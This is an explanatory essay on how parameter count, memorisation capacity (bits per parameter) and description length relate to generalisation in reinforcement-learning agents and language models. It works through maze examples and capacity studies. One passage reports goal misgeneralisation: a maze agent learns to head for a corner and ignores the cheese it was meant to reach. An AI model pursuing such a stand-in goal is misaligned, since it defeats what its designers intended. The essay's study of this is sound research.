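# How limits on model size affect memorisation and generalisation in learned agents

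## What is the difference between memorising and generalising, and why might size matter?

Machine learning is the practice of building software that adjusts itself to examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most current systems are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (or weights). A network may have a few thousand parameters or many billions. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures the error in the result, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times.

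A network can do well on its training examples by storing the right answer to each one, or by learning a rule that gives those answers and also applies to new examples. Memorisation is storing information about particular training cases that does not help with new ones. Generalisation is performing well on cases the network did not see in training. Researchers have long argued that the number of parameters helps determine which of these training produces, because a network too small to store every answer must learn the rule instead. This argument combines several claims, and some could be false even if others are true.

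### Two ways out of a maze

A learned agent is a system that has been trained to choose actions. Its policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward when its actions go well, and the training program adjusts the agent's parameters to favour behaviour that earned more reward.

Suppose an agent practises escaping from a fixed set of mazes and scores one point for each maze it leaves before time runs out. The way out of each maze passes 20 junctions, and at each one the agent can go left or right.

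One policy that earns full marks is a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each training case. The entry for one maze might begin left, left, right, left. Each turn takes one bit to store (the information in a single yes-or-no answer), so each maze takes 20 bits, plus a little more to tell the mazes apart.

Another policy is to keep the right hand on the wall, which means turning right where possible, otherwise going straight on, otherwise turning left, and otherwise turning round. In a maze whose inner walls all connect to the outer one, a walker who follows this policy from the entrance will eventually reach the exit. The instructions have the same length, an illustrative 500 bits, however many mazes there are.

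| Training mazes | Bits for the table | Bits for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 500 |

So the table is actually the shorter solution for anything under 25 mazes, and after that it loses by a margin that keeps growing. The training score registers none of this. It depends only on whether the agent got out, and both policies get out of every training maze. (If each step cost the agent something, the table could even come out ahead, since it can hold the shortest route through each maze while the wall-follower trudges into dead ends.)

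The difference appears on held-out cases, which are mazes that the experimenters set aside from training. The wall-follower can get out of these mazes too. The table has no entry for them, so an agent that relies on it has to guess, and it would guess right at 20 junctions in a row about once in a million attempts. The generalisation gap measures this difference as the average score in training minus the average score on held-out cases. The gap is informative only alongside the held-out score, because a model that performs at chance level everywhere has a gap of zero, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

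Some real agents behave almost like the lookup table. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in small grid worlds to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and then pick up a key. The best possible score was 2.1. In the simplest version, an open room, the agents reached 2.1 in training whether they practised on 10 layouts or 10,000. On new layouts, they scored −0.1 after training on 10 layouts, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

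The same researchers then tested one agent trained on only ten layouts, this time with internal walls. On a training maze it took a nearly optimal route, and it still coped when the environment made it repeat its previous move a quarter of the time. But when they started it elsewhere in the same maze, it struggled for the whole episode and achieved nothing. In an unfamiliar maze, it stayed near its starting corner until time ran out. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "soft" lookup table because the agent can cope with small disturbances.

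Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same pattern with randomly generated mazes up to 25 squares across. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92 on those and 68 on new ones, while agents trained on 128,000 scored 99 on both. The network's architecture stayed the same, and the gap closed because there were more training mazes. This fits the table above, since more mazes make the lookup table longer, but it only indirectly supports the idea that shrinking the network would also close the gap.

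Regularisation is another way to influence training, besides shrinking the network. It means any change to training that favours simpler solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. Cobbe and colleagues found that such a penalty narrowed the gap in another of their games with the network's size unchanged.

### The argument in three steps

Written out for the maze agent, the case for small networks goes like this:

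1. Below some number of parameters, the network cannot hold the table.
2. Training will then find a different solution that still performs well.
3. That solution will work on new mazes.

Several papers make versions of this argument. *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* (2018) recommends starting with a network just large enough to memorise the data, then retraining with fewer and fewer parameters, and predicts that accuracy will fall on the training data and rise on held-out data. *Too Big to Think* (2025) is perhaps the most direct, stating that small models cannot store their training data word for word and "are thus compelled to learn and apply underlying structure". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is one source of the argument as it applies to agents.

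"Compelled" is a strong word, and each step gives some reason to doubt it.

An agent may have enough capacity to memorise all its training layouts. Zhang and colleagues tested how much their agents could store by labelling every object in every training layout good or bad with a coin flip. The labels stayed fixed for each layout, so the agents could score well only by remembering them. With 1,000 layouts, the agents still averaged 2.0 out of 2.1 in training, but −0.1 on new layouts, where they had no labels to remember. With 10,000, the training score dropped to 1.2. The agents could no longer memorise every label, but they had clearly memorised many, because an untrained agent can expect a negative score in these rooms. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal study of copyright and generative models, makes a similar point about large models: one far smaller than its training data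 cannot memorise all of it but can still memorise some. A limit on size can therefore leave an agent remembering part of its training data and guessing the rest.

Training may also fail. A network too small to store the table may be too small to store the rule as well. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a network size that was enough for one task could not reach perfect held-out accuracy on another that required two steps of reasoning. Even when the rule would fit, training may not find it, because training proceeds by small improvements and part of a rule may earn no extra reward. An agent that has learned "turn right" without "otherwise go straight on" ends up facing a wall, and earns no more reward than one that has learned nothing.

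The third worry is that the compact solution may be the wrong rule, a problem that changing the number of parameters would not obviously fix. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed a maze game so that the cheese the agent had to reach was always in the upper right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" then earned the same reward, and both rules are short. When the researchers later put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues expect such stand-in goals to be easier to learn than the intended one, often because they rely on simpler features. If they are right, pressure towards simplicity could make an agent more likely to learn the wrong rule.

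The learned rule can also be hard to summarise. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network of 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained in this way. The network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, so neither "go to the corner" nor "go to the cheese" fully describes its behaviour.

### New mazes, and new kinds of maze

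An agent that "works on new cases" may be solving new mazes from the same distribution as the training mazes, which in practice means that the same generator produced them. Or it may be solving mazes from a different distribution, such as bigger mazes, mazes with loops, or mazes where the cheese has moved. Kirk and colleagues treat these as separate classes of problem. In both, the agent gets no practice on the new mazes before the test.

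The corner-seeking agent does very well in new mazes where the cheese is still in the corner, with almost no generalisation gap. Its flaw shows only when the distribution changes. The right-hand rule has a milder form of the same flaw. If a maze has a free-standing block of wall and the agent starts with its hand on that block, it will circle the block for ever. An experimenter who generated only loop-free mazes, as Cobbe and colleagues did, would never find this out.

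A preference for short solutions therefore helps on new mazes of the same kind as the training mazes, where any rule that fits a large and varied training set will probably keep working. On a different kind of maze, it helps only if the shortest rule that fits the training mazes is the one the designer intended. Most practical uses involve at least some change of this kind between training and use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that an agent's training and deployment will differ.

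### Real networks do some of both

The maze example separates the rule from the table, but trained networks usually mix the two. *Reason to Rote* trained models on reasoning problems after corrupting some of the answers. The models learned to give the corrupted answers, but their early layers still computed the correct one, and later layers overwrote it with the memorised mistake. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mixture in agents trained on many maze layouts with scrambled rewards. The agents had memorised which objects gave rewards, but they had also learned how to get around a maze in general, so they could cope with a new starting point.

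Memorising can also be useful. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A model that stores the penguin as an exception can keep a simple rule for other birds, while a model that changed its rule to cover penguins might make more mistakes about sparrows. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies this theoretically, in a setting where a network has to learn a rule and also store facts that no rule predicts. If an agent has a wall-following rule and a list of the mazes where that rule fails, a smaller network might lose the list or part of the rule.

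### Three meanings of "size"

People who argue about small and large models often have different quantities in mind.

The number of parameters is the easiest to state, because the designer fixes it before training starts.

The information a model stores, measured in bits, is how much its parameters hold about the particular training cases. A model's capacity is the most it can store under a given training procedure. Researchers measure capacity with random data because, as *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* explains, random data contain no pattern to infer, so the best any learner can do is memorise.

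The complexity of the function is the length of the shortest description of how the network maps observations to actions, ignoring how its parameters implement that mapping.

A network's parameter count doesn't determine how much it stores about particular mazes or how complicated a function it computes. A network of ten million parameters could solve mazes by always following the right-hand wall. This rule is a simple function, and the network would store nothing about any particular maze. Retraining the same network to memorise the turns for 10,000 mazes would leave its parameter count unchanged, but it would then store 200,000 bits and compute a very complicated function. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) gives an extreme case, a model whose predictions depend only on the sum of its parameters, so that even with a million parameters it would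 behave as if it had one.

Zhang and colleagues give a less contrived example. On 10,000 layouts with scrambled rewards, their larger networks scored 1.6 in training and their ordinary ones scored 1.2, so the larger networks could store more. On layouts with unscrambled rewards, both kinds scored 2.1 on new cases. The larger networks' extra capacity to memorise did not stop them from finding a policy that generalised.

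The three-step argument starts from the number of parameters and ends with a claim about the function the network computes. It is partly right, because a network with few parameters can hold only a limited number of bits, and so cannot compute a very complicated function. But a large network can still compute a simple function, and whether it does depends on which solution training tends to find among those that fit. Even for small networks, applying the argument requires knowing how many bits a parameter can hold, because that number determines how small a network must be before the table no longer fits.

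## How much can a network of a given size memorise?

A table of the turns for 10,000 mazes takes 200,000 bits. A network needs 100,000 parameters to store that table if each parameter can hold two bits, and 400,000 if each can hold only half a bit. Published estimates run from about half a bit to about four bits per parameter, so the size at which a network becomes too small to memorise is uncertain by a factor of eight, even before considering the particular task.

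### Counting bits in random data

Researchers measure capacity with random data, like the coin-flip labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A network trained on such labels for 1,000 pictures has stored 1,000 bits if it gets them all right, and nothing if it gets half of them right, because guessing would do as well.

Most networks output probabilities, which allow a finer count of what they have memorised. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) studied language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Instead of text, they used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has not seen a sequence can do no better than give each token a probability of 1 in 2,048.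 If training raises the probability of the correct token to 1 in 2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored the other 10 bits.

For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the total is:

memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − Σ log₂ (1 / p(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the trained model gives to sequence x, and the sum runs over all N training sequences. The first term is the number of bits in the data. The second is the number of bits someone with access to the model would still need to write the data down.

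In one test, Morris and colleagues made the sequences longer but kept their number at 4,096. The network had between 660,000 and 692,000 parameters, because longer sequences need slightly more.

| Tokens per sequence | Bits in the data | Bits memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 360,000 | 354,000 |
| 16 | 721,000 | 715,000 |
| 32 | 1,440,000 | 1,440,000 |
| 64 | 2,880,000 | 2,290,000 |
| 128 | 5,770,000 | 2,360,000 |
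| 256 | 11,530,000 | 2,440,000 |

With up to 32 tokens, the network stored nearly all the data. From 64 to 256 tokens, the data quadrupled but the memorised total rose by only 7 per cent.

The total levels off because the network has a limited number of possible states. With P parameters of b bits each, there are at most 2^(P × b) settings, so the network can't store more than P × b bits. For this network, with 16 bits per parameter, that limit is about 11 million bits. The plateau is less than a quarter of that, so training leaves most of the bits unused for storage. Researchers report the plateau as the network's capacity, but it is a lower bound, since better training might find settings that store more.

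### About 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues measured the plateau for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained networks with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters for a million steps each. Capacity rose in proportion to the number of parameters, averaging 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter was stored as a 16-bit number and 3.83 when it was stored as a 32-bit number. Individual networks in the 16-bit runs ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. The headline figure of 3.6 comes from fitting a straight line through the 16-bit results.

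Morris and colleagues tested their largest models, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, only indirectly. The test used how well a model predicted a passage to judge whether the passage had been in its training data. They expected success to depend on the ratio of the model's capacity to the amount of data. They fitted a curve to small models and used it to choose dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, and the smaller one 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98. All but the 0.66 are close to the predictions, which gives some reason to trust the straight line at sizes where nobody has measured the plateau directly.

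Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to a model of 2.2 million parameters. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The results agree well with those of Morris and colleagues, but stopping at 16,000 steps would have given an estimate of only about three bits per parameter.

### What happens with real text

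Real text has patterns, so a model can predict a training passage well either because it stored the passage or because it learned the language. Morris and colleagues give the example of asking a model for 2 to the power of 100. A model that can multiply could produce the 31-digit answer without having seen it.

Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language, usually a larger model trained on much more text. Suppose the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 60. The 40 bits saved are "unintended memorisation", meaning information about that particular passage. They count what the trained model has learned about the language in general as generalisation.

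They then trained models on web pages, after removing duplicates. While the dataset was small, unintended memorisation grew with it, as it had with random tokens. Once the data exceeded the model's capacity, unintended memorisation fell and predictions on new text from the same source improved. Near that point, these predictions got worse before they improved, a pattern known as double descent. The researchers also had models continue training passages from the first 32 tokens. Models with very small training sets reproduced every passage. With large training sets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages the model had never seen.

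Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation. This closely resembles the argument for small networks. The timing supports their explanation, since the improvement began at about the point where the data exceeded the model's capacity. But the growing dataset also gave the model better evidence about the language, so some improvement would have come anyway.

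Memorisation continued past the crossing point. A model of 20 million parameters, trained well past its capacity, could still reproduce a whole Japanese sequence from a single token. Of the 20 passages it had memorised most strongly, 17 contained text in languages other than English. The dataset was mostly English, so general patterns would have helped little with these passages, and the model seems to have used its remaining storage for them.

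### Why other estimates are lower

The oldest estimate is two bits per weight, which Morris and colleagues trace to work by Thomas Cover in 1965 and Elizabeth Gardner in 1988. It applies to the perceptron, a single-layer network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total is above a threshold. A perceptron with 100 weights can typically fit random yes-or-no labels for up to about 200 examples.

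Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also arrived at two bits per parameter for transformers trained on invented facts. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts without mistakes, and got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all but their smallest datasets.

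The lowest figures come from Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers on 100,000 random 100-bit strings and counted a string as memorised once the network predicted 90 per cent of its bits correctly. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a similar 0.785 bits per parameter with random labels.

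Much of the difference probably comes from how long the networks trained. Basareh and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li got two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only one bit when it appeared 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues showed some strings far more often than others, and the rarest appeared only about 40 times in a full training run of their deeper networks. Morris and colleagues presented about 40 times as many sequences in total. Training time also affects estimates of how large a useful model must be. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters with 100 passes through the data. More passes would presumably lower that number.

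The estimate also depends on how partial learning is scored. Morris and colleagues give credit for a half-learned sequence, while Basareh and colleagues give none unless the network has learned every fact in the set. The 90 per cent threshold can make the estimate too high or too low, because a string that the network predicts at 85 per cent counts for nothing and one that it predicts at 90 counts in full.

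Numerical precision affects capacity less than one might expect. Morris and colleagues measured only 9 per cent more capacity at 32 bits than at 16, and Allen-Zhu and Li still found a capacity of two bits per parameter when they stored each parameter in 8 bits.

Estimates of capacity per parameter can depend heavily on which parameters are counted. One network that Basareh and colleagues trained memorised 49,920 facts, containing about 700,000 bits, with 4,617 parameters in its main layers. It had about 316,000 more in an embedding table, which holds a list of adjustable numbers for each person, place or relation that the facts mention. The network therefore stored about 150 bits per parameter if only the main layers are counted, and 2.2 if the table is included. Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with a network's width. This does not appear to contradict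 the straight-line results, because nearly all the parameters in their larger networks were in the embedding table, and capacity over the whole network settled near two bits per parameter.

How much a fixed number of parameters can store also depends on where they are in the network. Tan and colleagues froze a model's parameters and attached small sets of extra ones, called adapters. Three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each stored between 2.03 and 3.06 bits per parameter, depending on which parts of the model they modified.

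### Larger networks also memorise faster

Nguyen and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer repetitions of a string to memorise it. The cause seems to be that networks get better at memorising with practice. When the researchers replaced every string with a new one partway through training, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. The largest single-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after one presentation. The experiments suggest that some layers learn a reusable way to tell strings apart, which makes it easier for other layers to store new ones.

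The argument for small networks usually rests on large networks having more capacity to memorise. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, large networks also reach their capacity sooner, so a larger network might memorise more in a short training run even when the data would fit in a smaller one.

### How few parameters could be enough?

*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) reviews mathematical results on how many parameters it takes to memorise any N examples if every parameter can be chosen perfectly. A number proportional to N is always enough for simple layered networks and, with minor conditions, for transformers. If no two inputs are too similar, a number proportional to the square root of N is enough. Ignoring constants, that would be a thousand parameters for a million examples.

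The square-root constructions appear to achieve a far better rate than anyone has measured because they need parameters with more and more digits as N grows. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters can hold them only if each holds about a thousand bits. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits per parameter. Yu and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of digits, some sets of N examples again require a number of parameters roughly proportional to N.

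The theorems also concern which settings exist, and training may not find them. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained small transformers on facts from a medical database. One network learned 46,811 of 50,000 facts, and another of the same design learned 86,776 of 100,000. The first network therefore evidently had room for the 3,189 facts it missed.

Some of Basareh and colleagues' datasets contained a regularity. If one person is another's sibling, for example, the reverse is also true, so half of the facts imply the other half. A network that used this regularity could be narrower. But when the researchers tuned only two training settings (the size of each adjustment and the number of examples per adjustment), these datasets needed networks just as wide as random facts did. Narrower networks were enough only after the researchers also tuned other settings, including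 weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. This bears on the argument for small networks, because limited size led to the more compact solution only with suitable training.

### A game agent and a language model

Two rough calculations show how much the data matter.

Suppose an agent with a 600,000-parameter network trains on 500 fixed levels of a video game, and each level takes 200 steps with 15 possible actions at each step. If every level plays out the same way each time, the agent only needs to memorise one sequence of actions per level. Specifying one of 15 actions takes log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, so storing all the sequences takes about 500 × 200 × 3.9 = 390,000 bits.

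The language model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the figures Morris and colleagues give for one recent model. Suppose each token contains just one bit that could not be predicted from general knowledge of the language, which is a deliberately low assumption. The table is then 15 trillion bits long.

| | Game agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600,000 | 8 billion |
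| Bits in the table | 390,000 | 15 trillion |
| Bits needed per parameter | 0.65 | 1,875 |

The game agent can hold its table on every estimate above except the very bottom of Nguyen and colleagues' range, but the language model cannot hold its table on any of them. It would need to store 1,875 bits per parameter, and each parameter has only 32 bits, even if all of them could be used for storage. The network with 600,000 parameters is therefore larger relative to its data than the one with 8 billion.

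The game calculation is the less reliable of the two. Many games require the same action over long stretches, which would shorten the table. But if a level took 1,000 steps, the agent would need 3.25 bits per parameter, which is possible only under the highest estimates. Random events would also lengthen the table, because the agent would need entries for situations off its usual route. The agent also has to use some of its parameters to recognise where it is.

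A reinforcement learning agent may also store less than these estimates suggest, because the transformer experiments trained networks by showing them the right answers. Tan and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning, using the same adapter on the same arithmetic problems. Both methods reached about 94 per cent accuracy on new problems, but the adapter stored about 57 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples with reinforcement learning, compared with 193 when it was shown the answers. In a second task, they hid random two-digit codes in the training data. The adapter that saw the answers stored 92 per cent of the information in the codes, while the one that learned from rewards stored none, because it hardly ever guessed a code correctly and so was hardly ever rewarded for one. A game agent with 15 actions will guess the right one much more often, and Zhang and colleagues'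 agents did memorise their coin-flip labels from rewards alone.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the language model can still store about 29 billion bits of its training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model can store far fewer arbitrary facts than its parameter count suggests, because regularisation discourages storing them and structured knowledge takes up much of the space. But Nguyen and colleagues note that some commercial language models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book when given its opening words.

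If the network can store two bits per parameter, an experimenter could make the game agent's table too long to fit by cutting the network to fewer than 195,000 parameters or by raising the number of levels above about 1,500. Unlike cutting parameters, adding levels would also give the agent more evidence about how the game works.

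## Why should a shorter description of the data predict better?

The minimum description length principle (MDL) extends the comparison between a maze table and a maze rule to data of any kind. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen published the first version in 1978. Under MDL, learning means finding regularities, and finding one makes it possible to write the data in fewer bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print it, and anyone who knows the program can predict how the sequence would continue. For 10,000 coin flips, the shortest program is almost certainly a print command followed by the flips themselves, which doesn't help predict the next flip.

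Most data contain some pattern and some noise, so Rissanen's description has two parts:

total bits = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down a hypothesis H, which could be a rule or a trained network. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data D for a reader who already has H. If H gives probability p to what happened in some case, that case adds log₂(1/p) bits to L(D | H), as in Morris and colleagues' measurements of memorisation. MDL selects the hypothesis with the smallest L(H) + L(D | H).

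A lookup table does not shorten the description by this measure. Recovering the data from the table takes no further bits, but the table itself takes as many bits as the data did. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that the bits have only moved from the data into the model.

### 1,000 choices between left and right

Suppose an agent's training data consist of 1,000 correct choices between left and right, with both directions equally common. A table of these choices takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a 200-bit rule gets 95 per cent of them right. To reconstruct the data, a reader who has the rule still needs to know which choices it gets wrong. Each choice the rule gets right adds log₂(1/0.95), or 0.074 bits, and each mistake adds log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits. The 950 correct choices and 50 mistakes therefore add about 286 bits, for a total of 486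 bits.

| Choices | Bits for the table | Bits for the rule and its corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 229 |
| 280 | 280 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 486 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,064 |

The rule saves about 0.71 bits per choice, so it takes about 280 choices to make up for the 200 bits needed to state the rule. With fewer choices, the table is the shorter description, and MDL gives no reason to believe the rule.

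A shorter description should predict better because its fit to the data is less likely to be luck, and a fit that isn't luck will probably continue to hold on new cases of the same kind. A table of 100 old choices is useless for predicting the next one, and a 200-bit rule that fits them may be no better. There are up to 2^200 such rules and only 2^100 possible sequences of 100 choices, so finding a rule that fits would be unremarkable even if a coin had decided them. But if a coin had decided 1,000 choices, the chance that at least one 200-bit rule would get 95 per cent of them right is less than 1 in 2^513. Such a rule saves 514 bits on the 1,000 choices, and the two numbers are close because each bit saved roughly halves the chance that the fit is luck.

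### The Occam bound

The counting argument leads to a guarantee about new cases, known as the Occam bound after Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

If somebody chooses a single model before seeing the data, its error rate on n independent training cases will usually be close to its error rate on new cases from the same source. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the error rate on new cases is higher by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

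Training complicates this because it searches through many models and keeps one that did well, which may have been lucky. A guarantee therefore has to cover every model that training might have picked. One way to get it is to give each model its own chance of failure, so that the chances add up to at most some small number δ.

The description lengths provide a way to divide up δ. Suppose the descriptions belong to a prefix-free code, in which no description is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the values of 2^(−L), added up over all the descriptions, come to at most 1. A model with an L-bit description can therefore have a failure chance of δ × 2^(−L). Setting this equal to e^(−2nε²) and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

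test error − training error ≤ √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.27 for the 200-bit rule and 0.59 for the 1,000-bit table. The rule was wrong on 5 per cent of the training choices, so it should be wrong on no more than 32 per cent of new ones. The table's guarantee is worthless because its margin alone exceeds the 50 per cent error rate of guessing. With 10,000 choices, the rule's margin shrinks to 0.08, but the table's stays at 0.59 because the table grows as fast as the data.

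The bound also applies to a mixture of the two, in which the agent stores its rule together with a list of the 50 exceptions. Listing them takes about 280 bits, almost exactly what the corrections took, so the total description hardly changes. But those bits now count as part of the model, so the guaranteed maximum error rate rises from 32 per cent to about 41. The agent may still do just as well on new choices, since a list of old exceptions may do no harm there. The bound only sets a maximum, and a model with a long description can still generalise well.

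### How many bits are in a trained network?

Applying this to a neural network requires measuring L. Counting 32 bits for every parameter is the obvious method, but it gives absurdly large values. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) considers two sets of labelled pictures, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). Each has ten possible labels, so writing down all the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits for MNIST and 166,000 for CIFAR-10. A network with a million parameters would take 32 million bits for its parameters alone.

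Most of those bits are unnecessary, because networks rarely need such precise weights. A weight between 0 and 1 takes about ten bits to write to the nearest thousandth, but little more than three to the nearest tenth. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed training with noisy weights to find out how much precision a network needs. Training adjusts a range of values for each weight instead of one exact value, and the network has to perform well with weights drawn at random from those ranges. The description length then depends on how far the trained ranges differ from those the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand, so a weight whose range still matches the agreed one adds nothing.

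The sender still has to transmit particular weights, but can use the free choice of a value within each range to carry part of some other message. The receiver gets those bits back, so they don't count towards the description of the network. This is called the bits-back argument, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) also traces to Hinton and van Camp.

Blier and Ollivier used noisy weights to describe the network and the labels together in 22,000 to 24,000 bits for MNIST and 89,000 for CIFAR-10. But the networks with the shortest descriptions were small, and on CIFAR-10 they labelled fewer than 70 per cent of new photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced the MNIST labels with random ones, training with noisy weights saved no bits, and the weights ended up holding no information. Ordinary training can make the same network fit random labels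 perfectly, but the network must then store at least as many bits as the labels contain.

A second method, prequential coding, avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver both have the pictures and start with the same untrained network and training program.

1. The sender transmits the first few labels without using a model.
2. Both sides train their networks on those labels, and so end up with the same weights.
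3. The sender uses the trained network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels. Good predictions make this batch shorter.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until no labels remain.

At the end, the receiver has every label and can also reproduce the fully trained network. Blier and Ollivier got much shorter descriptions this way, and their networks were much more accurate, correctly classifying 99.5 per cent of new MNIST digits and 93.3 per cent of new CIFAR-10 photographs.

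| Method | Bits for MNIST | Bits for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| 32 bits per parameter | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
| Noisy weights | about 22,000 | 89,000 |
| Prequential coding | 4,100 | 45,300 |

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) describes the prequential total as the area under a learning curve, which plots the bits needed to encode each new example against the number of examples already seen. The part of that area above the curve's final level is an estimate of the model's complexity. This part is small when the learner picks up a simple rule, because its predictions improve after few examples.

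This separates a rule from a table in the left-or-right example. Suppose one learner guesses the first 200 choices and then knows the 95 per cent rule. It needs 200 bits for those choices and 229 for the other 800, a total of 429. The finished rule would need 286 bits for all 1,000 choices, so the extra 143 bits count as the model's complexity. A learner that builds a table can only guess each new choice, so its total is 1,000 bits. Its finished table predicts every old choice perfectly, so all 1,000 bits count as the model's complexity.

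Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call these extra bits the prequential regret and tested whether they predict the generalisation gap. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths and training settings, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap. They compared this with published results from an earlier study with matching training settings, in which an estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the gap. The rank correlations were closer, at 0.88 for the regret and 0.47 for the earlier estimate. The correlation between the regret and the gap was similarly strong for 99 networks trained on a harder set of photographs. Three of those had a negative regret, which makes no sense as a description length. All three were small networks with so much weight decay that they could hardly fit their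 training data.

This is good evidence that the regret is a useful measure, but weaker evidence that a short description causes a small gap. The regret already includes predictions about examples the network has not yet trained on, so a network that generalised badly throughout training would have a large regret almost by definition.

Prequential coding also leaves out the network's design and the training program, which the receiver needs. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete description should include them. Blier and Ollivier's figure of 4,100 bits therefore doesn't count any knowledge of pictures that the designers built in.

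### Guarantees for language models

For a long time, bounds of this kind were useless for large networks because L was much larger than the amount of training data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds for language models by training networks that were easy to describe. They started with random weights, which can be recreated from one short number. They then trained only a short list of values, which a fixed formula turned into changes to the weights in parts of the network, so the description needs only the starting number and the list.

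They tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and measured error as the average number of bits needed to encode each token. This measure has no upper limit, so they gave it one by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions. Random guessing alone takes 15.62 bits per token. The bound for GPT-2 trained in the usual way was 70.76 bits, which guarantees nothing because it is worse than guessing. The bound for the easily described version was 12.12 bits. But that version was a poor model. It often wrote ungrammatical sentences and needed 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for ordinary GPT-2.

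So the model with the good guarantee was much worse than the model without one. Part of the difficulty was that the mathematics requires independent training cases. The words of a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues had to count each document as a single case.

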